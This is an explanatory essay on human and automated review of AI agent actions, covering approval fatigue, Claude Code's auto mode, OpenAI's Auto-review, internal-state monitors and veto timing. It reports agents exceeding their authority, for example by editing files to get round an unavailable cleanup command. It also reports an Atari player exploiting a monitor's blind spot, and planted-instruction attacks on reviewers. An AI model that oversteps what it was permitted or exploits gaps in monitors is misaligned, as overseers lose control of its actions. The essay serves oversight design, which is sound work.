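With a plain prompt, the volunteers in this experiment caught 45% of unsafe requests, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%. The tasks and people were very different, and so was the share of actions that were dangerous. Half of the volunteers' requests were unsafe, while each tester saw one dangerous command among perhaps dozens of harmless ones.

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, using a task like looking for weapons in luggage. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological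 Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

Eye-tracking and response times help explain why. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects before giving up, and they answer "nothing there" more quickly. They also become less willing to report a target, so they raise fewer false alarms but also catch fewer targets, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes. This is a reasonable way to minimize the number of mistakes. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99.9% of the time. Approving everything is a bad policy only because the one mistake may do far more harm than 999 needless refusals.

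Training does not remove the low-prevalence effect, which also appears in radiologists and airport screeners. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which the effect persisted when people were forced to wait before answering or were shown which parts of an image they hadn't looked at. Simply greying out the approve button for five seconds may therefore do little to help reviewers catch dangerous actions. However, all of this research concerns searching images, which is a different task from reading a command, so the size of the effect may be different for approval prompts even if its direction is the same.

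Reviewers who have pressed the same key many times may miss a dangerous action because they press it again before they have finished looking. In one experiment, participants caught many of these errors when they could correct their last answer. This is a reason to add a short delay before an approved action takes effect, so that reviewers can reverse a mistaken approval.

Habituation, the loss of attention to something that keeps appearing in the same form, can also do damage. It depends on how similar the prompts are and how often they appear, as well as on how rarely they matter. The Therac-25 operator, for example, had become insensitive to the machine's messages. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people accepted consent dialogs by rule of thumb when they looked like familiar boilerplate. Real failures with agents follow a similar pattern. In *When AI Agents Act on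 Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified 695 documented incidents and found some in which supervision had lapsed while the system was still performing as expected. Incident collections leave out the dangerous requests that people refused, so they can't show how often reviewers catch dangerous requests.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, and it can affect even the first request a reviewer sees. Approval prompts encourage it because they present an action the agent has already chosen. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants used an automated aid that recommended manoeuvring left or right. They followed its advice 75.3% of the time when it was correct and 56.6% of the time when it was wrong, so they could evidently tell the difference somewhat but still followed most of the wrong advice. Participants with a more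 transparent version of the aid followed wrong advice 60.6% of the time, compared with 51.3% for the others. This difference was not statistically significant, but it does not support the idea that explanations alone protect people from automation bias.

Reviewers often don't have the information they need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 31 of them, an approval prompt had shown a command without showing what it would do to the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains, and even a vigilant reviewer can't judge code they can't see. Showing fewer prompts, a remedy for fatigue, wouldn't solve this problem because each prompt would be just as uninformative.

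### Pilots who had to give consent

Tiredness and the rarity of dangerous actions can't explain every miss by human reviewers. In an experiment by Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter, pilots trained on the Boeing 757 let conflicting clearances through while doing a familiar job, even though every scenario contained a conflict.

Olson and Sarter (1999), in *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, distinguish conflicts over the goal from conflicts over how the automation carries it out. An instruction to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft's current one is a goal conflict, because nobody can comply with it. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine, but the automation does more or less than the pilot expects, or acts in a way the pilot doesn't want. Pilots were particularly bad at detecting implementation conflicts, and *Management by consent in human-machine systems*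 reports that they were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

Pilots probably miss changes they didn't ask for because they stop checking once they see that the automation has done what they asked. Olson's review of cockpit research gives an example. When a pilot enters a different landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude restrictions for the approach, on the assumption that they no longer apply. The new runway appears as requested, so pilots often don't notice that the restrictions are gone.

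An agent does the same thing when it adds a blind copy to an email the user asked for. The officer sees the right recipient and the right report, and has no particular reason to look for a second address. The browser card's warning about unmentioned recipients addresses this weakness.

Automatic data entry made errors harder to catch in a 1999 simulator study that Olson describes. When a system loaded air traffic control's clearances into the aircraft's computers automatically, pilots were less likely to notice an instruction to descend to an altitude above them. When the aircraft then climbed, some tried to fix an autopilot that wasn't broken, because they had lost track of their own altitude. Typing in the altitude had kept pilots aware of it, much as typing the treatment data had made the Therac-25's operators look at the settings.

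Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that trust also mattered. Pilots detected conflicts less well when they had high trust in air traffic control, and also when they had low trust in the automation. The first result makes sense, because a pilot who trusts the source of an instruction has less reason to question it. A finance officer may likewise approve a bad payment because it seems to come from her director. The second result is harder to explain, but perhaps pilots who distrusted the automation were busy watching it and had less attention left for the clearance.

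### What Article 14 expects of an overseer

European law will soon depend on people doing this job well. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and intervene or stop the system. The article also names automation bias as something overseers should remain aware of.

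These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices. An agent that only pays a hospital's suppliers would probably fall outside both groups.

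Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate. A provider could give its overseers training, a clear screen and a stop button, and they might still approve most of the dangerous requests that reach them. Knowing about automation bias also doesn't ensure that overseers will resist it. The pilots knew that their automation could make mistakes, and the prevalence effect persists in professionals whose job is to look for rare dangers.

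However, Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that oversight is effective, and a measured catch rate would be the most direct evidence. The article comes closest to specifying a veto point in its rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions for law enforcement and border control, the rule requires two-person approval in consent mode, meaning that nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

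### Testing reviewers with harmless requests

An organisation can find out how well its own reviewers perform by repeatedly running a test like Anthropic's during their real work. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) suggest, as one check, that banks periodically inject proposals that are wrong but harmless and intercept them before they run. They argue that a bank should not get credit for human approval just because its software requires it. The approval log must also show that reviewers take time and sometimes edit or reject proposals. If reviewers accept everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would classify the agent as one that works on its own and asks for help only when it needs it, whatever the software settings are.

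Airports in many countries already test baggage screeners with a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a gun or an explosive into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. As Becker and colleagues explain, screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard have to take further training.

For the hospital's payments, the gateway could create a test request to pay a genuine Northfield invoice into a different account. The officer sees an ordinary card, and only the gateway's records identify it as a test. The gateway records a catch if she rejects the request. If she approves it, the gateway records a miss, blocks the payment and shows her what she overlooked. The substituted account should belong to the hospital, so that a payment released through a gateway fault would do no harm. The gateway should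 also hold back all tests while a real emergency request is waiting.

Measuring an officer's catch rate precisely takes many tests. If she catches 15 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 51% and 91%. If she catches 75 out of 100, the range narrows to between 65% and 83%. An officer who answers 100 requests a week, two of them tests, would need almost a year to complete 100 tests. The hospital could get there sooner by pooling the results of several officers, but it would know less about each one.

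Frequent tests give a quicker answer, but they also change the catch rate they measure by making bad requests more common. This change may itself be useful. In an experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students searched for a letter T among shapes like the letter L, with a T present in one search in ten. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers added 50 searches with feedback, many or all of which contained a known target. False alarms stayed below 2.2% in every condition. Later experiments suggested that the added searches worked mainly by making targets seem more common, not through the feedback alone. If so, a catch rate measured during testing would probably fall once the tests stopped.

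*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to improve the detection of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also raised false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. The evidence therefore gives hospitals more reason to use test cases to measure reviewers' performance than to improve it.

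The tests also have to resemble the real dangers. When Becker and colleagues had people search for two different letters, the test searches mainly helped them find the letter that appeared more often in those searches. An officer tested only on altered account numbers may become very good at catching them but still miss forged invoices. The hospital's tests should therefore include duplicate payments, unfamiliar recipients and, occasionally, a sequence like the auditor's file, in which the last step looks fine on its own.

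Separate results for each kind of danger are more useful than a single score. Suppose the officer catches 18 of 20 duplicate payments but only 4 of 20 altered account numbers. Telling her to be more careful would probably achieve little, but the gateway could show her the account number from the last payment beside the new one. Repeating the same 20 tests would then show whether she catches more of the altered numbers.

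## Automated reviewers that decide in the human's place

Every time the hospital's officer answers a card, the gateway records the request and her decision. With enough of these records, a computer could learn to imitate her and answer the cards itself. This decision proxy would work all night without approval fatigue, but it might repeat her mistakes.

### An early proxy that learned from people

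In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this on AI systems that learn Atari games by trial and error. Such a system has to make a mistake before it can learn to avoid it. Mistakes are harmless in a game, but the researchers wanted a method for settings where even one is unacceptable, such as driving among pedestrians.

The researchers first defined a catastrophe for each game. For the AI player, this meant shooting its own barriers in Space Invaders or losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Two of the researchers then watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the player was about to cause a catastrophe, they substituted a safe move and penalised the player. The researchers trained a neural network called the Blocker on these recorded decisions, and set its threshold to favour blocking safe moves over missing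 catastrophic ones. The Blocker then supervised the player at full speed for 12 to 24 hours.

With the Blocker in place, the player caused no catastrophes in Pong and Space Invaders and still learned to play well. A player that received large penalties but no blocking never stopped causing catastrophes, and in Pong this was because it kept forgetting what it had learned about them. The Blocker therefore has to stay in place even after the player seems to have learned to avoid catastrophes.

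The Blocker worked less well in Road Runner, where the player could earn extra points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the player began waiting for the Coyote in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker failed to detect the danger. Deaths rose almost to the level without supervision. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker cut the death rate by a factor of 20, so some of the failures evidently came from the human decisions the Blocker had copied. The retrained Blocker still allowed about one death per 10,000 frames, compared with 50 without supervision.

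Saunders and colleagues also calculated how much human labour the method needs by multiplying the seconds a person spends on each observation, the number of observations per catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes in the training set. For Pong, this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about four hours. But once the player had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one only about every 100,000 observations. If it had been that safe from the start, the labelling would have taken 110 days. A hospital would face the same problem if its agent made one dangerous request in 1,000, because its officer would have to answer 120,000 cards before the proxy had 120 examples of dangerous requests to learn from.

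Language models have reduced the need to train reviewers on examples of disasters, because a designer can give a model a written policy instead. In robotics, people still train reviewers by experience. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an agent that learns when to interrupt a robot, what to do instead and when to hand back control, while a person can still take over as a last resort.

### Four kinds of proxy

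| Kind | What it receives | What it can guarantee | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The operation and its arguments | The same answer to the same request | Whatever the author of the rules didn't foresee |
| Shield or runtime monitor | Measurements of the system it protects | Safety, if its model of that system is right | Dangers outside the model |
| Language-model classifier | The request and part of the conversation | Nothing, though testers can estimate its error rates | Effects that the text doesn't reveal, and limits on what the user agreed to |
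| Internal-state readout | Numbers computed inside the agent's own model | Nothing, though testers can estimate its error rates | Bad actions that the agent's model treats as permitted |

The hospital's ban on paying accounts outside the supplier register is a fixed rule, which an auditor can read and an engineer can test on every account in the register. Fixed rules work less well when it is hard to tell a request's effects from its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that asks to run "make clean && make". This deletes temporary files and rebuilds the program in one project, but deletes the source code and its history in another. Each project has its own file defining what "clean" does, so a rule that checks only the command would treat both requests the same way.

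People also write rules that are too broad. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had created a standing rule to allow certain shell commands, according to Anthropic. Many of these rules allow any program written in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as allowing everything.

### Shields and the fighter aircraft

A shield, or runtime-assurance monitor, protects a system by handing control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. Suppose an agent controls the hospital's vaccine refrigerator and switches the compressor off when electricity is expensive. The vaccines must not exceed 8 °C. With the compressor off, the refrigerator warms by 0.1 °C a minute, and it keeps warming for up to five minutes after the compressor restarts. (These figures are invented.) A monitor that hands control to an ordinary thermostat at 7.5 °C will keep the vaccines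 within that limit, whatever the agent was trying to do. If the monitor takes a reading only once a minute, it has to switch at 7.4 °C, because the temperature can rise by 0.1 °C between readings.

In general, the monitor allows an action only if the simple controller could still keep the system safe afterwards. If that is true at the start and the monitor checks it before every step, the simple controller will always be able to keep the system safe. This is a proof, which no language model can provide, but it holds only if the figures are right. If somebody leaves the refrigerator door open, the vaccines may warm by much more than the assumed 0.1 °C a minute.

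The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the American F-16 fighter repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the aircraft is about to run out of room for this escape, the system takes control, flies the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot. It acts late so that it seldom interrupts a pilot who is flying low on purpose, and the pilot can override it. The system vetoes the pilot, who may be unconscious from the forces of a tight turn and unable to answer a prompt. It would not stop the pilot from attacking the wrong target, because it models only the aircraft and the ground.

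Designers can replace the verified parts with learned ones, but they lose the proof. *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems* (2018) describes earlier work in which a classifier detects unsafe states and hands control to a policy learned from human demonstrations. The classifier can miss an unsafe state, and the policy can fail to escape from one.

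The hospital's medication server would be hard to shield with either method. Unlike the refrigerator, it has no safe fallback, because it can cause harm whether it is connected or not, and nobody has an equation for what happens on the wards.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Language-model classifiers can judge requests that nobody listed in advance and that have no simple physical model. One of the best documented is auto mode, the classifier that outperformed the human testers in Anthropic's experiment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three routes an action can take.

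Actions that only read or search run immediately, as do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let any program run, since the most damaging commands would otherwise skip the classifier. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because the user can inspect and reverse them later with version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

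The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to block when in doubt, gives a one-word answer. If it allows the action, the action runs; otherwise, the same model reviews the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the filter, so the slower reasoning runs only on the few that look suspicious.

At both stages, the model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead it to approve something dangerous. It also doesn't receive the results from the agent's tools, such as the text of a web page, because they might contain an attacker's instructions. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

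The classifier doesn't see the agent's explanations or the tool results, so if the agent asks to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. But when Anthropic included this material, the classifier did worse on a set of real overreaching actions. Anthropic also tried showing it only the agent's actions. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

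The written policy has more than 20 default rules about what to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or switching off logging. Under the policy, the classifier should also treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A user who asks the agent to "clean up old branches", for example, hasn't authorised it to delete every matching branch on a shared server. The classifier should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, even if the user asks.

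When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not try to get around the block. After three consecutive denials, or 20 in a session, auto mode hands control back to the human. If nobody is present, the process ends instead.

That limit helps explain why the second stage is necessary. On 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic's staff, the filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while both stages together blocked 0.4%. A session would reach 20 denials after about 235 harmless calls at the first rate and about 5,000 at the second. But the second stage also overturns some correct blocks, which raised the miss rate on 52 real overreaching actions from 6.6% with the filter alone to 17% with both stages.

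### How often auto mode is wrong

A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions is about nine misses. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The interval assumes that the 52 are a fair sample of dangerous actions, but they came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any overreach that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. One user had said to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic reports finding no change to the instructions that would fix this without doing more harm than good.

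*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested that weakness with 128 requests that made the user's goal clear but left the exact target, the extent or the risk vague. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of those that went too far (95% confidence interval, 74% to 87%). More than a third of the 253 actions never reached the classifier because they were edits inside the project. For example, when the usual command for a cleanup task wasn't available, agents edited the underlying files to get the same result.

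Auto mode did little better on the 160 actions that the classifier judged. It caught about 30% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones, so its decisions here didn't help separate the two. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose hard requests, and they present the gap between their result and the 17% as a difference in workload, not a contradiction. People often disagree about what a vague instruction permits, so some of the "misses" may be actions that a reasonable user would accept. Even so, a hospital whose staff give short, vague instructions shouldn't expect the 17%.

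Ji and colleagues ran their test before April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. During a two-week trial, the research company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, including whether a code repository was public and whether it held unsaved work. Its miss rate on the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. These tests did not include vague instructions, so the weakness that Ji and colleagues found may well remain.

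### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar reviewer, called Auto-review, that covers a smaller share of its actions. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted space where it can edit chosen folders and run local commands but can't reach the network. Auto-review decides only on requests to act outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count from OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted a user. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

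The two companies made opposite choices about what to show the reviewer. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, its reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and tool results, along with the user's messages and the exact request. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it seldom does. This access should let the reviewer find out where "job abc123" came from, but it also exposes the reviewer to the persuasive explanations and planted text that Anthropic's design keeps out. No published test gives both kinds of material to the same reviewer on both companies' tasks, so it is hard to say which choice is better.

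Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 90.3% of artificial cases of overreach. It caught 99.3% of artificial cases in which planted instructions told the agent to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload files. When they added deletion and tampering to the second group, the figure fell to 90.2%, which they attribute mostly to missed cases that weren't serious. They give no catch rate for real dangerous actions. Auto-review also approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. This suggests few false blocks, but a reviewer that approved everything would score 100% on this test.

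Anthropic commissioned one test of both products, in which a company called Trajectory Labs planted malicious instructions where an agent would read them, in 72 scenarios with ten attempts each. According to Anthropic, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against its latest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Anthropic published the results in an announcement promoting auto mode, shortly after OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review.

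The comparison also provides very little information about auto mode. Without any reviewer, attacks on Anthropic's models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, which would be less than one success in 720 attempts. The models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. The test is more informative about Auto-review, because attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and no reviewer. On those figures, Auto-review and its sandbox prevented about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

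### Reading the agent's internal state

A language model computes long lists of numbers as it processes text, and these can contain information that never appears in its answer. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) used these numbers to predict whether an agent was about to exceed its authority.

The researchers built pairs of tasks that differed in one fact, such as whether a policy allowed the agent to export some data. They then recorded numbers inside the model after it had finished reasoning but before it wrote the tool call. The forecast is a weighted sum, w·φ + b, where φ is the list of recorded numbers, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The training examples included the same action with and without permission, so the forecast couldn't succeed just by recognising risky kinds of action. They set the threshold so that the alarm would go off for 10%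 of authorised critical actions.

The readout's forecast scored a turn that broke the rules higher than one that didn't 94% of the time. A language model that read the agent's written reasoning did equally well, so the readout's advantage is that it needs less time and computation. It took 9 to 19 microseconds on an ordinary processor, while the language model had to read about 4,000 tokens (pieces of words) for each action and took 33 seconds.

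Fayyazi and colleagues then used the alarm to control the agents. The first time the alarm went off in a session, the system adjusted the model's internal numbers and had it write the turn again. Each later time, it held the action and asked an approver. They started these runs just before points where an agent had originally broken the rules, so violations were much more common than in ordinary use.

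| Model | Sessions with a violation, no control | With the alarm and approver |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 70% | 9% |
| Qwen3.8 | 41% | 7% |
| Muse | 35% | 20% |
| gpt-oss | 78% | 60% |

The agents completed about as much authorised work as before. However, the approver in these runs was a program that applied each task's permission rule, which a hospital's officer could not do. In a separate analysis of recorded requests, a language model acted as approver and passed unclear cases, 25% of the requests, to a person. This kept the benefit.

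The alarm also has to check every action. When the researchers intervened only once, 70% of the violations they had prevented in Gemma-4 happened a few turns later anyway.

The readout seems to measure whether the model treats an action as unauthorised, not whether it is. When an attacker planted instructions signed in the user's name, the agents took them as genuine and the alarm didn't go off. After the researchers retrained the readout on 29 tasks of this kind, the control system cut successful attacks from 11.7% to 5.7% on one model and from 28.5% to 17.5% on another. A hospital could run the readout itself only on a model whose internal numbers it can read. For a closed model rented over the internet, it would need the vendor to run the readout.

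### What a second reviewer adds

Every kind of proxy misses something, and using two reviewers and blocking an action if either objects helps only when one catches what the other misses. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, adding the testers to the classifier caught only six more among 1,053 commands, because the two tended to miss the same ones.

The testers rejected about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were least useful on the commands where the hospital would need them. Reviewing everything twice would also take a lot of time to gain six catches. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, people would have to review about 175,000 commands for each extra catch. At 16 seconds each, the median time for a plain prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, that is about 800 hours. The estimate is rough because it rests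 on only six catches, but even if it were wrong by a factor of three, the extra review would be a poor use of a security officer's time.

A better human reviewer, who caught half of what the classifier missed, would raise the total caught from 89.0% to about 94.5%. The hospital might get closer to this by having its officer study a few important requests rather than see everything. Auto mode works partly this way, since it brings in a person after the classifier has flagged actions several times. That person may look harder than the testers did because the flags give them a reason for suspicion. But if they review the way the testers did, the most suspicious sessions will go to a reviewer weaker than the classifier.

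Adding another automated reviewer doesn't help much if both miss the same things. Wu and colleagues tested this with 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool that also deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a matching task with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They also used 682 broader tasks from an existing benchmark. In all these runs, auto mode used a GPT-5.6 model as its classifier, so the results don't describe the version Anthropic sells.

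| Reviewer | Harm on the broader tasks | Harm with hidden damage | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Fixed rules, with a language model for unclear cases | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Trial run first, in place of auto mode's classifier | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

The last row is Caper, the researchers' own system. It runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, records which files changed and what the command tried to send, and shows a short report to a language model. If the model approves, the changes stay; otherwise, Caper restores the earlier state and tells the agent why.

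Caper's language model blocked 62% of the harmless twins when it had the conversation but no report. It blocked the same share when it had to predict the effects from the command and the files involved, though it then prevented slightly more harm than with the report. It needed the report of what had actually happened to distinguish the twins from the harmful actions. Stricter instructions to a reviewer that reads only text would therefore have prevented more harm only by blocking more legitimate work.

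The researchers tested their own system on tasks that suit it, and none of the tasks included an attacker who knew about the trial run. The method also works only for actions that a system can try out first. The hospital could try out a deletion on a copy of its files, but it can't try out a payment to Northfield without sending the money. For payments, the supplier's delivery records might serve as the second source of evidence.

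Some actions never reach any of the reviewers, so a more accurate classifier, or a second one, wouldn't catch them. Auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project, and Auto-review doesn't check anything inside the sandbox, where Codex can still delete the user's work.

### Who answers for a proxy's decision

The finance officer authorises a payment by approving it, whereas a proxy that approves the same payment only predicts that somebody with authority would have agreed. The classifier's mistakes about consent are therefore more serious than they may sound, because an action can be safe in general even though nobody permitted it.

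*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests automated reviewers on the same operation under four different sets of permissions. One reviewer failed to return a usable answer on 67 of 160 inputs. A gateway has to treat these failures as refusals, or it will approve requests that the reviewer never judged.

Anyone who can write in the user's name can also use the user's authority. In *Ajar* (2026), auto mode allowed every call when the instruction to make it appeared as the user's own input. This is reasonable if the user really wrote it. But when one agent delegates work to another, the second agent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally be. Anthropic therefore has the classifier check the task at handoff, when it is still clear that the first agent chose it, not the user.

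Giving a proxy the power to refuse raises the opposite problem, because a user may have good reason to overrule it. In Codex, the user can approve a single retry of the exact action that Auto-review denied. Auto-review considers that approval but can still refuse if the organisation's policy forbids that kind of action. To do something on auto mode's list of absolute prohibitions, a user has to leave the mode or run the command by hand. Both products let an organisation write rules that bind its own staff, and the hospital would want such a rule for changes to supplier accounts.

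Some users have an automated reviewer they never chose. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), new interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan unless somebody has changed the setting. A shared project's settings file can't switch contributors into auto mode, so a stranger can't choose their reviewer that way. But if auto mode allows a command that wipes a database, the programmer can fairly say she never saw it, and the vendor can point to its advice that people review important changes themselves.

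A hospital that wants someone accountable for every decision could make one person responsible for the proxy as a whole, including what it may approve, how often it is wrong and when to switch it off. This would be better than keeping a human reviewer who catches far fewer dangerous requests than the proxy would. The gateway's log should record the model version, the policy in force and the evidence the proxy received, so that the person responsible can find out why a bad request got through.

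She would also need to retest the proxy whenever the vendor changes it, since the error rate from April may not apply in August. The hospital could use the same harmless test requests it uses for its officers. An officer might take a year to answer 100 of them, but a proxy could answer 1,000 in an afternoon. If it missed 17%, the hospital would know its miss rate on such tests to within about two percentage points.

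## Whether a veto can arrive in time

A reviewer who recognises a bad request can stop it only if the rejection arrives before the point of no return. For the hospital's officer, the time this takes has five parts. The gateway has to notify her, she has to become free to look, and she then has to read the request, decide, and send her answer to something that can still stop the action. Her veto arrives in time if

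notice + wait + reading + decision + transmission < time to the point of no return

Suppose the agent asks to disconnect the medication server (all figures are invented). The notification takes 5 seconds to reach the reviewer's phone, and she takes 50 seconds to leave what she is doing. She reads the request in 20 seconds, then spends 4 minutes on the phone with the supplier. Her answer takes 1 second to travel back, bringing the total to 5 minutes 16 seconds.

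If the gateway gives her a two-minute veto window in exception mode, the disconnection goes ahead while she is on the telephone. In consent mode, the server stays connected until she answers. This delay is harmless if the alarm was false but may do harm if it was real.

She could meet the two-minute limit by not calling the supplier. But the call was her only source of evidence from outside the system, so a short window can lower the quality of her answers as well as their number.

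A veto also takes longer if nobody knows who is allowed to issue it. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI companies' public documents don't name who has the authority to pause, restrict or reroute an agent used inside the company. Someone may well have that authority in practice, but an officer who has to find that person at night may run out of time to stop the action.

### How many answers fit in a window

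Suppose review times follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and a few are very long. With an average of m seconds, the share of answers that arrive within a window of w seconds is 1 − e^(−w/m). The table uses an average of 33.2 seconds, taken from the time volunteers needed with the ledger screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. Those volunteers rejected 75.8% of unsafe requests.

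| Veto window | Answers that arrive in time | Unsafe requests stopped in exception mode |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 26% | 20% |
| 26 seconds | 54% | 41% |
| 60 seconds | 84% | 63% |
| 100 seconds | 95% | 72% |
| No limit | 100% | 76% |

The 26-second row matches the time that a person at QNET would have had to interrupt the isolation of the workstation.

These figures are probably too generous. The 33.2 seconds was a median, and in an exponential distribution the average is higher than the median. If half the answers take longer than 33.2 seconds, only 19% arrive within 10 seconds and 71% within 60. The distribution also includes answers given within one second, although nobody can read a request that fast. The volunteers were already looking at the screen, so their times exclude the notice and the wait that follows it, and a queue of earlier requests would lengthen that wait.

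The last column also depends on the assumption that response time is unrelated to difficulty. If doubtful requests take longest to judge, the answers that arrive too late will tend to be the important ones.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot, an American air-defence system, can run in either consent or exception mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that in semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with the system since the late 1970s, and warned in 1992 that the Army was heading for trouble with automatic mode.

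On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. Their radar displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply, most likely because the Tornado's equipment had lost power without warning the aircrew.

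A minute was enough time for an answer, but the battery had little information to base one on. The codes for a second identification system were not loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning that the battery was cut off, not that it fired by itself. The inquiry describes the crew as launching the missile, but the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, calls the Patriot's operating protocol in that war "largely automatic", so it is uncertain which mode the battery was in.

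The inquiry also found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited a little longer to fire, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. The crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, which would have been appropriate against a real missile.

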